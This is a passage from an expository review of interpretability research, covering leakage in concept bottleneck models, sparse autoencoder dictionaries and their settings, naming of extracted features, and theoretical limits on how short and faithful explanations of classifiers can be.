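Almudévar and colleagues think that the original design never contained a bottleneck. Training requires each score to predict its concept, but nothing requires it to contain only that concept, and in the worst case a score with enough room could encode the whole image. They propose adding the missing condition,

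I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

where Zⱼ is the model's representation of concept j. Once the true value of the concept is known, its representation should reveal nothing more about the image. To approximate this, they set a fixed target for each yes/no concept, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalise the squared distance from the target. Lizards and newts would then get the same score for "long body", apart from some random noise, and a correction would change only what it is supposed to change.

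The reptile model would also go back to 75%. Almudévar and colleagues accept that concepts rarely determine the label in practice, and they attribute the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to the chosen list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues offer guidelines for reducing leakage because, they argue, these models need to be interpretable in high-risk uses.

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same fact about incomplete lists and draws the opposite conclusion. Concept labels are expensive, nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need, and even automatically generated lists leave models less accurate than ordinary networks. If a model has to be accurate with such a list, information must reach f by another route. He therefore wants designers to control leakage instead of eliminating it, and calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The extra information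 must be sufficient, meaning that it makes up for what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where R is the part of the model's representation that does not stand for any concept. And each concept must stay localised in its own component, so that a correction changes that component and leaves R alone.

For the reptile model, this could mean adding one unnamed unit that responds to scaly skin. The score for "long body" could then be the same for lizards and newts, and confirming that a newt has a long body would no longer make the model classify it as a reptile.

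To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty to training. The algorithm replaces the concept scores with their true values and measures the error on the label that remains. Anything hidden in a single score such as 0.83 disappears in the replacement, so it pays to store the extra information elsewhere. If f is flexible enough and corrections affect only the concept components, the lowest possible error is

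H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the error means increasing the information in R. This covers only the first condition. He has no comparable guarantee for the second, and relies on the hypothesis that networks tend toward simple solutions and that the simplest solution keeps each concept in one place.

### The experiments on incomplete lists

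Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs after cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22. An independently trained bottleneck model, his example of a model with very little leakage, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed units and the new penalty classified 73.3% correctly. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well (AUCs of 93.9% and 93.7%). After users corrected several concepts, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts corrected. Leakage therefore doesn't rule out correction by hand, although critics had often claimed that it does.

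Espinosa Zarlenga reports that without the penalty, some leaky models, including the hybrid, hardly responded to corrections when the list was incomplete. Once he added the penalty, even an ordinary network with no training on the concepts began to respond, and the units he had set aside for the concepts predicted them with an AUC of 81%. He found the same pattern on four other tasks. On one of these, which had very few photographs per class, he also had to switch off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training to keep models from memorising the cases.

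He then tested whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the independent model by listing the five inputs with the largest weights in f for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, the hybrid and the independent model shared 2.0. He argues that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is hard to see why the hybrid doesn't.

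Two models with almost the same top five concepts differ by 26 percentage points in accuracy, and the 500 unnamed units are the obvious source of the difference. Each unit may have a small weight, but together they determine the predicted species of many birds. Comparing only the largest weights misses their effect.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this type of complaint that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. The concepts on such a list can't fully explain a bird's species, but if f receives only those concepts, their values fully explain its predictions, including the wrong ones. In the reptile example, the named concepts lack half a bit of information whatever the designer does. In the leak-free model this loss appears as errors, so it falls under the input limit. The leaky model classifies every animal correctly, but its named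 concepts can't explain why it accepted the lizard and rejected the newt, so the loss has moved to the vocabulary limit.

The better choice depends on what the explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that partial explanations are still useful and that experts often give them too. He sees no reason to accept a large drop in accuracy for the same partial explanation. That seems right for a birdwatcher who wants the correct species. An auditor, however, may want to know whether a knee model's prediction could have depended on the clinic's X-ray machine or the patient's race. With a strict bottleneck, she would still have to check the concept detectors for such influences, but 500 unnamed units add another route that the concepts don't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate and doesn't try to refute them because, he says, they apply to neural networks in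 general.

He also accepts that leaky models can respond badly to corrections when new cases differ from the training data. A related problem appeared in one of the robot experiments, where Skirzyński and colleagues gave the models a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training data, although the rule depends only on whether feet are pointed or flat. Forty per cent of the test robots had other foot shapes, so all six concepts were false for them. With every concept corrected, the ordinary bottleneck model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

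Concept embedding models could in principle overcome the gap, since they pass on information from the image beyond the listed concepts. Before any correction, they classified more of the robots correctly (85.8%, against 77.6%), which supports Espinosa Zarlenga. With every correction made, the difference was smaller (87.6% against 85.7%), and neither model did better than the ordinary network's 88%. The embedding model did carry information about the new feet, since a linear rule fitted to robots with those feet could recover whether they were pointed or flat 99% of the time. But the model had learned to use that information only for the shapes it was trained on.

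*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the middle position that task leakage can be useful if designers control it well, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Kalampalikis and colleagues build a model close to this position. The designer decides which concepts may influence which labels, and information outside the concepts goes through a separate channel, with a penalty that discourages f from depending on it. They don't count use of this channel as leakage, but they propose measuring how much predictions rely on it. A simple version would be to switch off the unnamed unit in the reptile model and measure the drop in accuracy, which is from 100% to 75%.

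## Features extracted from inside the network

Every concept bottleneck model starts from a list of concepts that a person or a piece of software wrote. Researchers can instead extract the list from the network's own activity, which might reveal distinctions that nobody had thought of. Most of this work concerns language models. A language model is a classifier whose labels are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that could come next in a text, so both limits apply to it too. Different settings of the extraction method produce different lists, so someone still has to choose among them.

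### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a network processes a token, the activity of each layer is a list of n numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in this space instead. They usually assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that each property of the text has its own direction, and that the activity is the sum of the directions for the properties present, each multiplied by a strength. There may be far more properties than units, but any one text has only a few of them.

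A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form. The *encoder* turns the activity x into a list of m strengths,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ removes negative values and keeps most strengths at zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activity from the strengths:

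x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction. The whole set of directions is the *dictionary*, and each direction with its strength is an *entry*. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)).

The first term is the *reconstruction error*. S is a *sparsity penalty*, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. Nobody supplies labels, so someone has to find out what an entry stands for by looking at the texts for which its strength is high.

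One way to test a dictionary is to pass x̂ to the rest of the network in place of x, which is the idea behind the completeness score for concepts. Leask and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A dictionary with 768 entries preserved 91.5% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, and one with 49,152 entries preserved 97.8%, where 0% is the result of setting the layer's activity to zero.

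A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activity well even if its entries don't match the properties the network represents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries would be enough, one for each colour and shape. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activity for a blue square is their sum. The six-entry dictionary reproduces this activity with two entries, each at a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only "blue square" at a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activity exactly, so the nine-entry dictionary does better on the training objective because its penalty is lower. An analyst who searches it for "blue" will find three entries, none of which stands for the colour alone.

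### The settings

The analyst chooses a layer, and the dictionary can describe only distinctions present in the activity there. She also chooses how many entries may be active at once, though nobody knows the right number for a real network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features. A dictionary with 20 active entries recovered 98.4% of the features, and one with 50 recovered 23.4%.

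The training text also matters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a dictionary trained on web pages. One of its entries is active for islands and beaches on web pages, and inside nested indentations in computer code. Two runs with different random starting points but otherwise identical settings also produce partly different dictionaries.

Most of the dispute is about the two remaining choices, the size of the dictionary and the assumption that features are directions that add together.

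### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides the entries of a smaller one, in which case dictionary size would only set the level of detail, like recording age by decade or by year. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for the newer Gemma 2 2B. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. The error falls if an entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rises if the smaller dictionary already had that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

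There were too many combinations to try, so they sorted the entries by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For GPT-2, entries with no counterpart above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no such counterpart among the 768 entries of the smallest dictionary. One of the 657 is active for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. A small dictionary's errors therefore come partly from features it lacks entirely.

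The other 879 entries resembled existing ones. Some were narrower versions, which researchers call *feature splitting*. In a well-known case, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three entries, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. Others of the 879 resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

To study such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the dictionary with 49,152 entries. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The entry for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

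That test is somewhat generous, because the descriptions of the parts came from another prompt that summarised the entries using them, including the entry to be identified. The simpler directions also accounted for only 55% of the variance in the originals, so the Einstein entry may be partly a combination of general properties and partly something specific to Einstein. The result is still evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary will consist of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features, and advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

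### Why the objective splits hierarchies

Dorrell argues that the objective would split a hierarchy of categories even if the network represented one, so splitting does not show that networks represent only specific categories.

Suppose a network represents "dog" by one direction and adds a perpendicular direction, also of length 1, when the dog is a labrador. A dictionary with these two entries has a penalty of λ for other dogs and 2λ for labradors. If the labrador entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, that entry alone can reproduce the activity for a labrador, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The dictionary has the same number of entries and a lower penalty, but its "dog" entry is now inactive for labradors, which is called *feature absorption*. An analyst who checks whether the "dog" entry is active will wrongly conclude that a text about a labrador isn't about a dog.

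Dorrell derives a general condition for when two entries can coexist in an optimal dictionary. Take the strength of "labrador", subtract its average, and rescale it so that its lowest value is −1. Then look at the range of values it takes while "dog" is off. The condition requires

−(cosine similarity of the two directions)

to lie within that range. For unrelated features, the range typically covers everything from −1 to 1, so any angle will do. But a labrador entry is always off when the dog entry is off, so its range is the single value −1. The cosine similarity would have to be 1, which would make the two directions the same. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an entry that is active only when another one is.

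Splitting also has no natural stopping point under this objective. Whenever two entries are active for a case, a single entry pointing at that case would score better. With enough entries, the best dictionary has one for every case, or one for every group of cases that lie in the same direction from a central point. This dictionary would resemble the surrogate that agrees with the record by listing every past case.

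Dorrell checked the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of entries on text like its training data. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and the number grew when he applied the dictionary to layers further from the one it was trained on. The condition can therefore also be used to test, with little computation, whether a dictionary suits new data. The condition applies to the version of the objective that penalises the sum of the strengths, and Dorrell notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

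A general category can still be recovered after its entry splits, because a text is about a dog if either the "dog" or the "labrador" entry is active. But the reader has to know which entries to merge, and the dictionary doesn't contain that information.

### Curved families of features

A single direction suits a property that varies in degree, but the day of the week isn't such a property. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in a day, a temperature, an age or a colour, and plotted the activity in one of its layers. The days formed a loop, and the colours lay on a curved surface. When the researchers gradually shifted the activity from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape seems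 to affect what the model does.

A flat loop of the days of the week needs only two entries, one for each coordinate, provided that a constant offset keeps both strengths positive. Both entries would be active for every day, and neither would mean anything alone. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. In what they call *tiling*, seven entries could each cover the part of the loop around one day. These entries are easy to name, but the names don't show that the days form a cycle.

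They prove that an idealised decoder will capture a family that lies in k dimensions if the reconstruction error is small enough, k entries span those dimensions, and the cosine similarity between any two entries is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for the loop. The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains the right entries, but training may not produce them. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture they call *dilution*, in which many redundant entries, some selective and some not, cover the same stretch of the curve.

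In artificial data with known curved shapes, a dictionary of 512 entries captured the shapes best when about four entries could be active at once. A separate search for entries that tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, could still recover the shapes afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that people should interpret groups of entries rather than single ones. Their description of activity as a sum of curved shapes is a working model, and they do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

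### The case for atomic features

The evidence so far suggests that a dictionary reflects its settings as much as the network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the opposite view, starting from the assumption that the linear representation hypothesis is true. Suppose the network has M real features, or *atoms*, at most K of them are present in any text, and their strengths can be recovered from the activity. If every combination of K atoms occurs in enough variety, any other dictionary that reproduces the activity exactly must use at least K entries for some text. If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2K for some text.

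Their intuition comes from ordinary words. Someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree anywhere else, she would have to say "sidewalktree without the sidewalk", which again takes two terms.

Real dictionaries are smaller than M and only approximate, so Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a second result about those. If p_i is the share of texts that contain atom i, a dictionary of m entries recovers that atom when

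p_i ≥ C × T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of the shares of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall off as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only as √m, although far more were recoverable in simulations. It also requires the analyst to choose the right number of active entries.

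The theory's three predictions were tested on two models that turn texts into embeddings, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The tests used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on embeddings of 90 million texts.

- Many entries should persist as the dictionary grows. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
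- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26% and 59% had a match across different collections. For principal components, an older way of finding directions in data, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. On tests with geography, biological species and the first letters of words, the general and the specific features were both easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries.

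The last prediction implies that a general feature lost to splitting should eventually come back, and the feature for words beginning with "a" did. The table shows how often the entry that best matched "begins with a" was active for each of four groups of these words.

| Entries in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
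| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The larger dictionaries also had more active entries per text, 128 instead of 32. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active entries.

This helps reconcile their results with Dorrell's. Their autoencoders limit the number of active entries but don't penalize strengths, so "dog" and "labrador" can both be active without penalty until the limit is reached. Dorrell's penalty applies to every strength at any size. The same point may also explain part of the contrast with Leask and colleagues, whose dictionaries grew from 768 to 49,152 entries while the average number of active entries stayed between 35 and 44.

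The persistence is evidence against the idea that dictionaries are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence for atoms. Two entries matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows their directions to be about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions, but an entry for scientists and one for physicists might well count as a match. Nearly a third of the entries failed to persist, and for most pairs of collections a large share had no match. The tests also covered only embeddings of whole texts. Leask and colleagues studied the activity inside a model that predicts tokens, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say such activity should be tested next. They also reply that straight features can produce the curves if the features' strengths are correlated, and they recovered dates and colours from small sets of entries.

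### Extracted features as inputs to a classifier

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a dictionary keeps the information that people need. They built 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the raw activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token, and another on the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder for the same model. The classifiers trained on features did not outperform those trained on raw activity, including when examples were scarce, when one label was much rarer than the other, and when some labels were wrong (summarised in Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

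By the data-processing inequality, the strengths cannot carry more information about a label than the activity they come from. They could still have helped by making that information easier to use, as squaring x₁ did for the linear predictor. This should matter most when data is scarce, so the failure in that setting is the most informative part of the result.

Some studies found an advantage for extracted features, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such results depend on the classifier used for comparison. In one study, that classifier used only the activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the classifier combine activity from the whole text, much of the apparent advantage of combined features disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think this accounts for every disagreement between studies, because they also differ in models, data and feature selection.

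Results on changing a model's behaviour are similar. When tested on making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from raw activity scored 84.5 and one computed from extracted features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so part of the gap may be due to that difference rather than to the dictionary.

### Finding concepts nobody listed

In all these tests the experimenter already knew the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the poor results, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts the user couldn't have named in advance. For example, someone who wants to know what makes a headline popular doesn't know which concepts to look for, whereas someone who wants to detect happy tweets can collect examples and train a classifier.

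Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of headlines and picked the features that best predicted how many people engaged with each headline. A language model then described those features in words, and the descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about protest get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older text analysis methods, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

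An imperfect entry matters less here than in detection, because once researchers have named the concept in a hypothesis, they can label the headlines for it directly and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder. If the entry missed half the headlines about protest, the new labels would correct the omission.

In a second example, a language model was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, researchers found that entries for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the second line began. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and interventions on the entries supported this. Few analysts would have thought to test for "rabbit" that early.

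The argument is persuasive about the kind of task, but its evidence is selective. Several of the people who make it also developed the headline method, and they drew the distinction after seeing the results. Lamsiyah and colleagues give much the same practical advice in their survey, which covers a wider range of studies. They recommend starting with an ordinary classifier on the raw activity when the target is known. They find an autoencoder more compelling when one detailed list can serve many questions, or when the autoencoder has been shown to be more precise or efficient.

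Extracting features from a network can also reveal concepts that an analyst wouldn't have thought to test. An analyst using TCAV would miss a network's reliance on chest drains unless she tested for them, whereas an autoencoder trained on the network's activity might learn a dictionary entry for them. But if drains were rare in the training images or the dictionary were too small, they could end up in the reconstruction error, where the analyst would be just as unlikely to notice them.

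### Whether the network uses the feature

An extracted feature can predict a concept perfectly without contributing to the network's output. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish whether a feature contributes to the output from whether it has a clear meaning and whether it is useful, and point out that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

The natural test is to change an entry's strength and observe the output. Anthropic, an AI company, raised the strength of an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a chatbot that brought the bridge into its answers. Such edits need some care. If the analyst replaces the activity x with an edited reconstruction, she also throws away the reconstruction error, and the output may change for that reason alone. She can avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes,

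x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f),

where f′ is the list of strengths after the edit.

Even a clean edit can mislead researchers about what the network uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which a direction has two components, one that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Moving the activity along this direction transfers the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer through a route the network never used before the edit. Conversely, if the network computes something in two ways, removing one of them may change nothing, although the network was using it.

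Showing that an explanation is faithful therefore takes more than a successful edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for tests that make meaningful changes to the text and for checks of other possible routes.

### Naming what an entry stands for

Extraction produces directions and strengths, so describing them in words is a separate step with its own vocabulary. Dictionaries are too large for people to name every entry by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some texts for which an entry is active and some for which it isn't, and ask what the active ones have in common. They then check the name by having a language model label new texts for the concept and comparing the labels with the entry's strengths on those texts.

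A name can pass this check and still be much too broad. Suppose an entry is active only for electrical transformers, and the language model names it "electricity". Researchers test the name on 100 texts for which the entry is active and 100 random texts, two of which happen to be about electricity. Predictions based on the name are right for 198 of the 200 texts, or 99%. If the researchers replace the random texts with 100 texts about batteries and power lines, only half the predictions are right. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a description as well supported only if it has been tested against such near misses and distinguishes the entry from similar entries.

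Some entries have no good name, which was also a problem for the open-vocabulary explanations of single neurons. One of the 4,096 entries in a dictionary for gemini-embedding-2 is active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the question of whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the rival robots in the Transformers films. "Change" would cover some of these, but the entry is inactive for many texts about change. The largest dictionary has separate entries for the films, the electrical devices and the general idea of change.

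Names also depend on the texts people look at. Anyone who examined Dorrell's entry using web pages would call it "islands and beaches", but that name would be useless to someone analysing code.

Single tokens can be too coarse to express a concept even when the network's activity represents it precisely. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, study methods that read this activity directly, without a sparse autoencoder, by ranking the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. Most concepts take more than one token. In one example, a model had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it first had to identify the object as a black hole, but the method could list only "black", in eighth place, so a reader couldn't tell whether the activity concerned a black hole or something else black.

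Gong and colleagues use the top-ranked tokens as the beginnings of phrases and have the model complete them, given the original text. They then put each candidate phrase into a fixed, unrelated sentence, record the activity it produces there, and rank the candidates by how closely that activity matches the original activity. On 2,400 prompts for each of five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on how the tokens were ranked, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of phrases. Replacing the activity for one phrase with that for another changed the models' answers to match, so the phrases identify activity that affects those answers.

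Adding the right phrase to the candidates by hand raised the success rate from 23–62%, depending on the model and the token-ranking method, to 80–99%. Most of the failures therefore came from never proposing the phrase, since the activity usually contained enough information to recognise the concept once someone had put it into words.

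## Whether every learned distinction can be put into words

A feature may go unnamed only because nobody has proposed the right phrase, but some features may be nameless for a deeper reason. Someone who says that a distinction can't be put into words may mean any of three things:

- The vocabulary has no description of it, however long. The second bank's letters could mention only two age bands, so no letter could say "under 25".
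- It has only a very long description. If a bank refused 500 applicants who had nothing in common, the only way to describe the group would be to list them.
- It has a short description that people can't learn to apply. "The X-ray has an even number of dark pixels" is easy to understand, but no radiologist could tell by looking.

A finer vocabulary would fix the bank's letters, but it wouldn't help a radiologist count pixels by eye.

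### Counting properties and descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) suggests that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of its case is a counting argument that treats a property of a network's internal activity as the set of states that have it. A description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, so one could list all possible descriptions in order of length. If there are infinitely many states, this list can't cover every property.

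We can show this by assigning a different state to each description on the list. We then define a property P that includes each of these states if and only if its assigned description doesn't apply to it. P disagrees with every description about at least one state, so no description on the list picks out P.

The argument shows that every language leaves some properties undescribed. It doesn't show that some property can't be described in any language, because someone could add a word for a missing property P. But teaching that word would be difficult, since any finite set of examples of P would also fit infinitely many other properties.

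The argument's weak point is its assumption that a layer has infinitely many states. A layer with 4,096 units, each with its activity stored in 16 bits, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, a finite number with almost 20,000 digits. In principle, anyone could describe any property of the layer by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but reply that the list may be longer than any description scientists could use. Their claim about real networks is therefore only that some properties have no description that isn't very long.

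Almost no property has a description much shorter than a full list of which states have it. There are 2ᴺ possible properties of N states, because each state can either have a property or lack it. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ bit strings are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one property in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the N-bit list. The same count applies to classifiers, with cells (combinations of feature values) in place of states. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 cells, so most possible classifiers need about 1,024 bits, or 128 characters of ordinary text. With 30 features, most need over a billion bits, or as much text as about 270 novels.

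### What training selects

Training doesn't pick properties at random. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these sets are arbitrary divisions of the state space. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks a regularity and takes part in the network's computation. They leave the question of which representations a network has to experiments.

We can learn almost nothing from the counting argument about the distinctions a network learns, because the network is itself a description of every distinction it draws. Suppose the layer belongs to a network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each. The weights and a short program to run them describe any yes/no answer that the network computes from the layer, and together they take up about 128 billion bits. This is far less than the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits that most properties of the layer need, so the distinctions a network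 uses all belong to the tiny minority with comparatively short descriptions.

But 128 billion bits would still fill some 32,000 novels, so a reader needs to know how much shorter than the network a description can be. Some features can be described much more briefly. A direction in this layer, for example, is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 8,000 characters, or a few pages. A reader could have all the numbers for a nameless dictionary entry and still be unable to say which texts it fits, which is a bigger problem than the entry's length.

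Pierucci and colleagues make a similar distinction between identifying a feature and interpreting it. Researchers might be able to locate a feature, measure it and predict the effect of changing it without being able to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for features that recur reliably, affect the output, and get only weak or unstable names. The last criterion is a poor test of whether a name exists, because a feature can lack a stable name just because nobody has thought of one, as in most of Gong and colleagues' failures.

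The examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical. One is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes it, but the feature might represent something more specific. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because their methods start from human labels, or judge features by whether people can name them. This is a fair criticism of methods such as TCAV. The criticism explains how researchers could have missed features without human names, but it isn't evidence that networks have them.

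### Trading length for error

Allowing a few errors can make an explanation much shorter. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies this trade-off using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. If f is the classifier and K(g) is the complexity of an explanation g, then

ε(k) = the lowest error between f and g, over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

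One can also fix the error and ask for the shortest explanation that achieves it, which describes the same trade-off from the other side.

Suppose a bank records ten yes/no features, and all 1,024 combinations of them are equally common among applicants. Its classifier refuses everyone without a job and approves everyone else, except in ten combinations, where it does the opposite for no apparent reason. The rule "refuse anyone without a job" therefore disagrees with the classifier for about 1% of applicants. Adding one exception to the rule takes ten bits and reduces this error by only about 0.1 percentage points. An exact explanation needs about 100 bits more than the rule, and most readers would be better off with the rule alone.

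If the classifier's decision were arbitrary in every cell, there would be no cheap rule to start from. For a large table of random yes/no answers, information theory gives the best possible trade-off:

| Share of cells the explanation gets wrong | Length needed, as a share of the full table |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 0% |

Rao's proof shows that an explanation of a random yes/no function has an error of at least 25% if its length is at most about 18% of the full table's, which agrees with the table above. Rao makes the stronger claim that this holds until the explanation is almost as long as the full table. That is false, because an explanation that copies 90% of the table and answers "approve" for the rest would be wrong in only about 5% of cells.

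The paper's central theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the classifier must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost immediately from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes something, since an explanation that agreed everywhere would be a shorter program for the same classifier. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation and the classifier differ on, which could be one or half of them. A classifier with many weights isn't necessarily complex in this sense, because a short program may compute the same thing. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so an analyst can't use it to find out whether her classifier has a short exact explanation.

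Rao also considers functions whose output changes gradually with the input. Such a function can be described approximately by dividing the inputs into boxes and giving one output for each box. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. To keep the error within 0.05, this method needs 10 boxes for one feature, 225 for two, and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

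Those numbers depend on describing the function in boxes. The average of ten features also changes gradually, but a one-line formula describes it exactly. Rao's lower bound, which is meant to show that any explanation of such a function must grow in the same way, can't hold for all of them, because a function that always outputs 3 satisfies the definition and needs only one number to describe it.

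### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that also takes accuracy into account. They show that these four conditions can't all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation, which requires it to be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program could use it to compute the system's output probabilities to any precision.

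The proof rests on an inequality. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, it is

average of −log₂ Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y | x).

Here x is the input, y is the correct output, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the system assigns to y. The first term is small if the system performs well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and its average measures how complex the task is.

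The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets a computer reproduce the system's probabilities. With those probabilities, it can encode the correct output in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, since likely outputs get short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program for producing y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

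Suppose the correct answers to a set of questions have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and the system's first term averages 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of how the system answers one question then needs about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters. If a designer limits the explanation to 100 characters, or 800 bits, the first term has to rise to about 9,200 bits, which means a much worse system.

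Suzuki and Wang use the result to sort existing methods. Partial explanations, such as those that assign credit to features, are not completely faithful. A surrogate that replaces the original system can be its own faithful explanation, but it performs worse. The table adds two cases that follow from the same inequality.

| What people are given | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Credit for each feature, or a description of part of the behaviour | Complete faithfulness |
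| A short surrogate that replaces the original system | Good performance |
| The network's full program and weights | An understandable explanation |
| A short, exact rule for a simple task | Complexity of the task |

A surrogate that only explains the original system, as in LIME, belongs in the first row, because the original continues to make the decisions.

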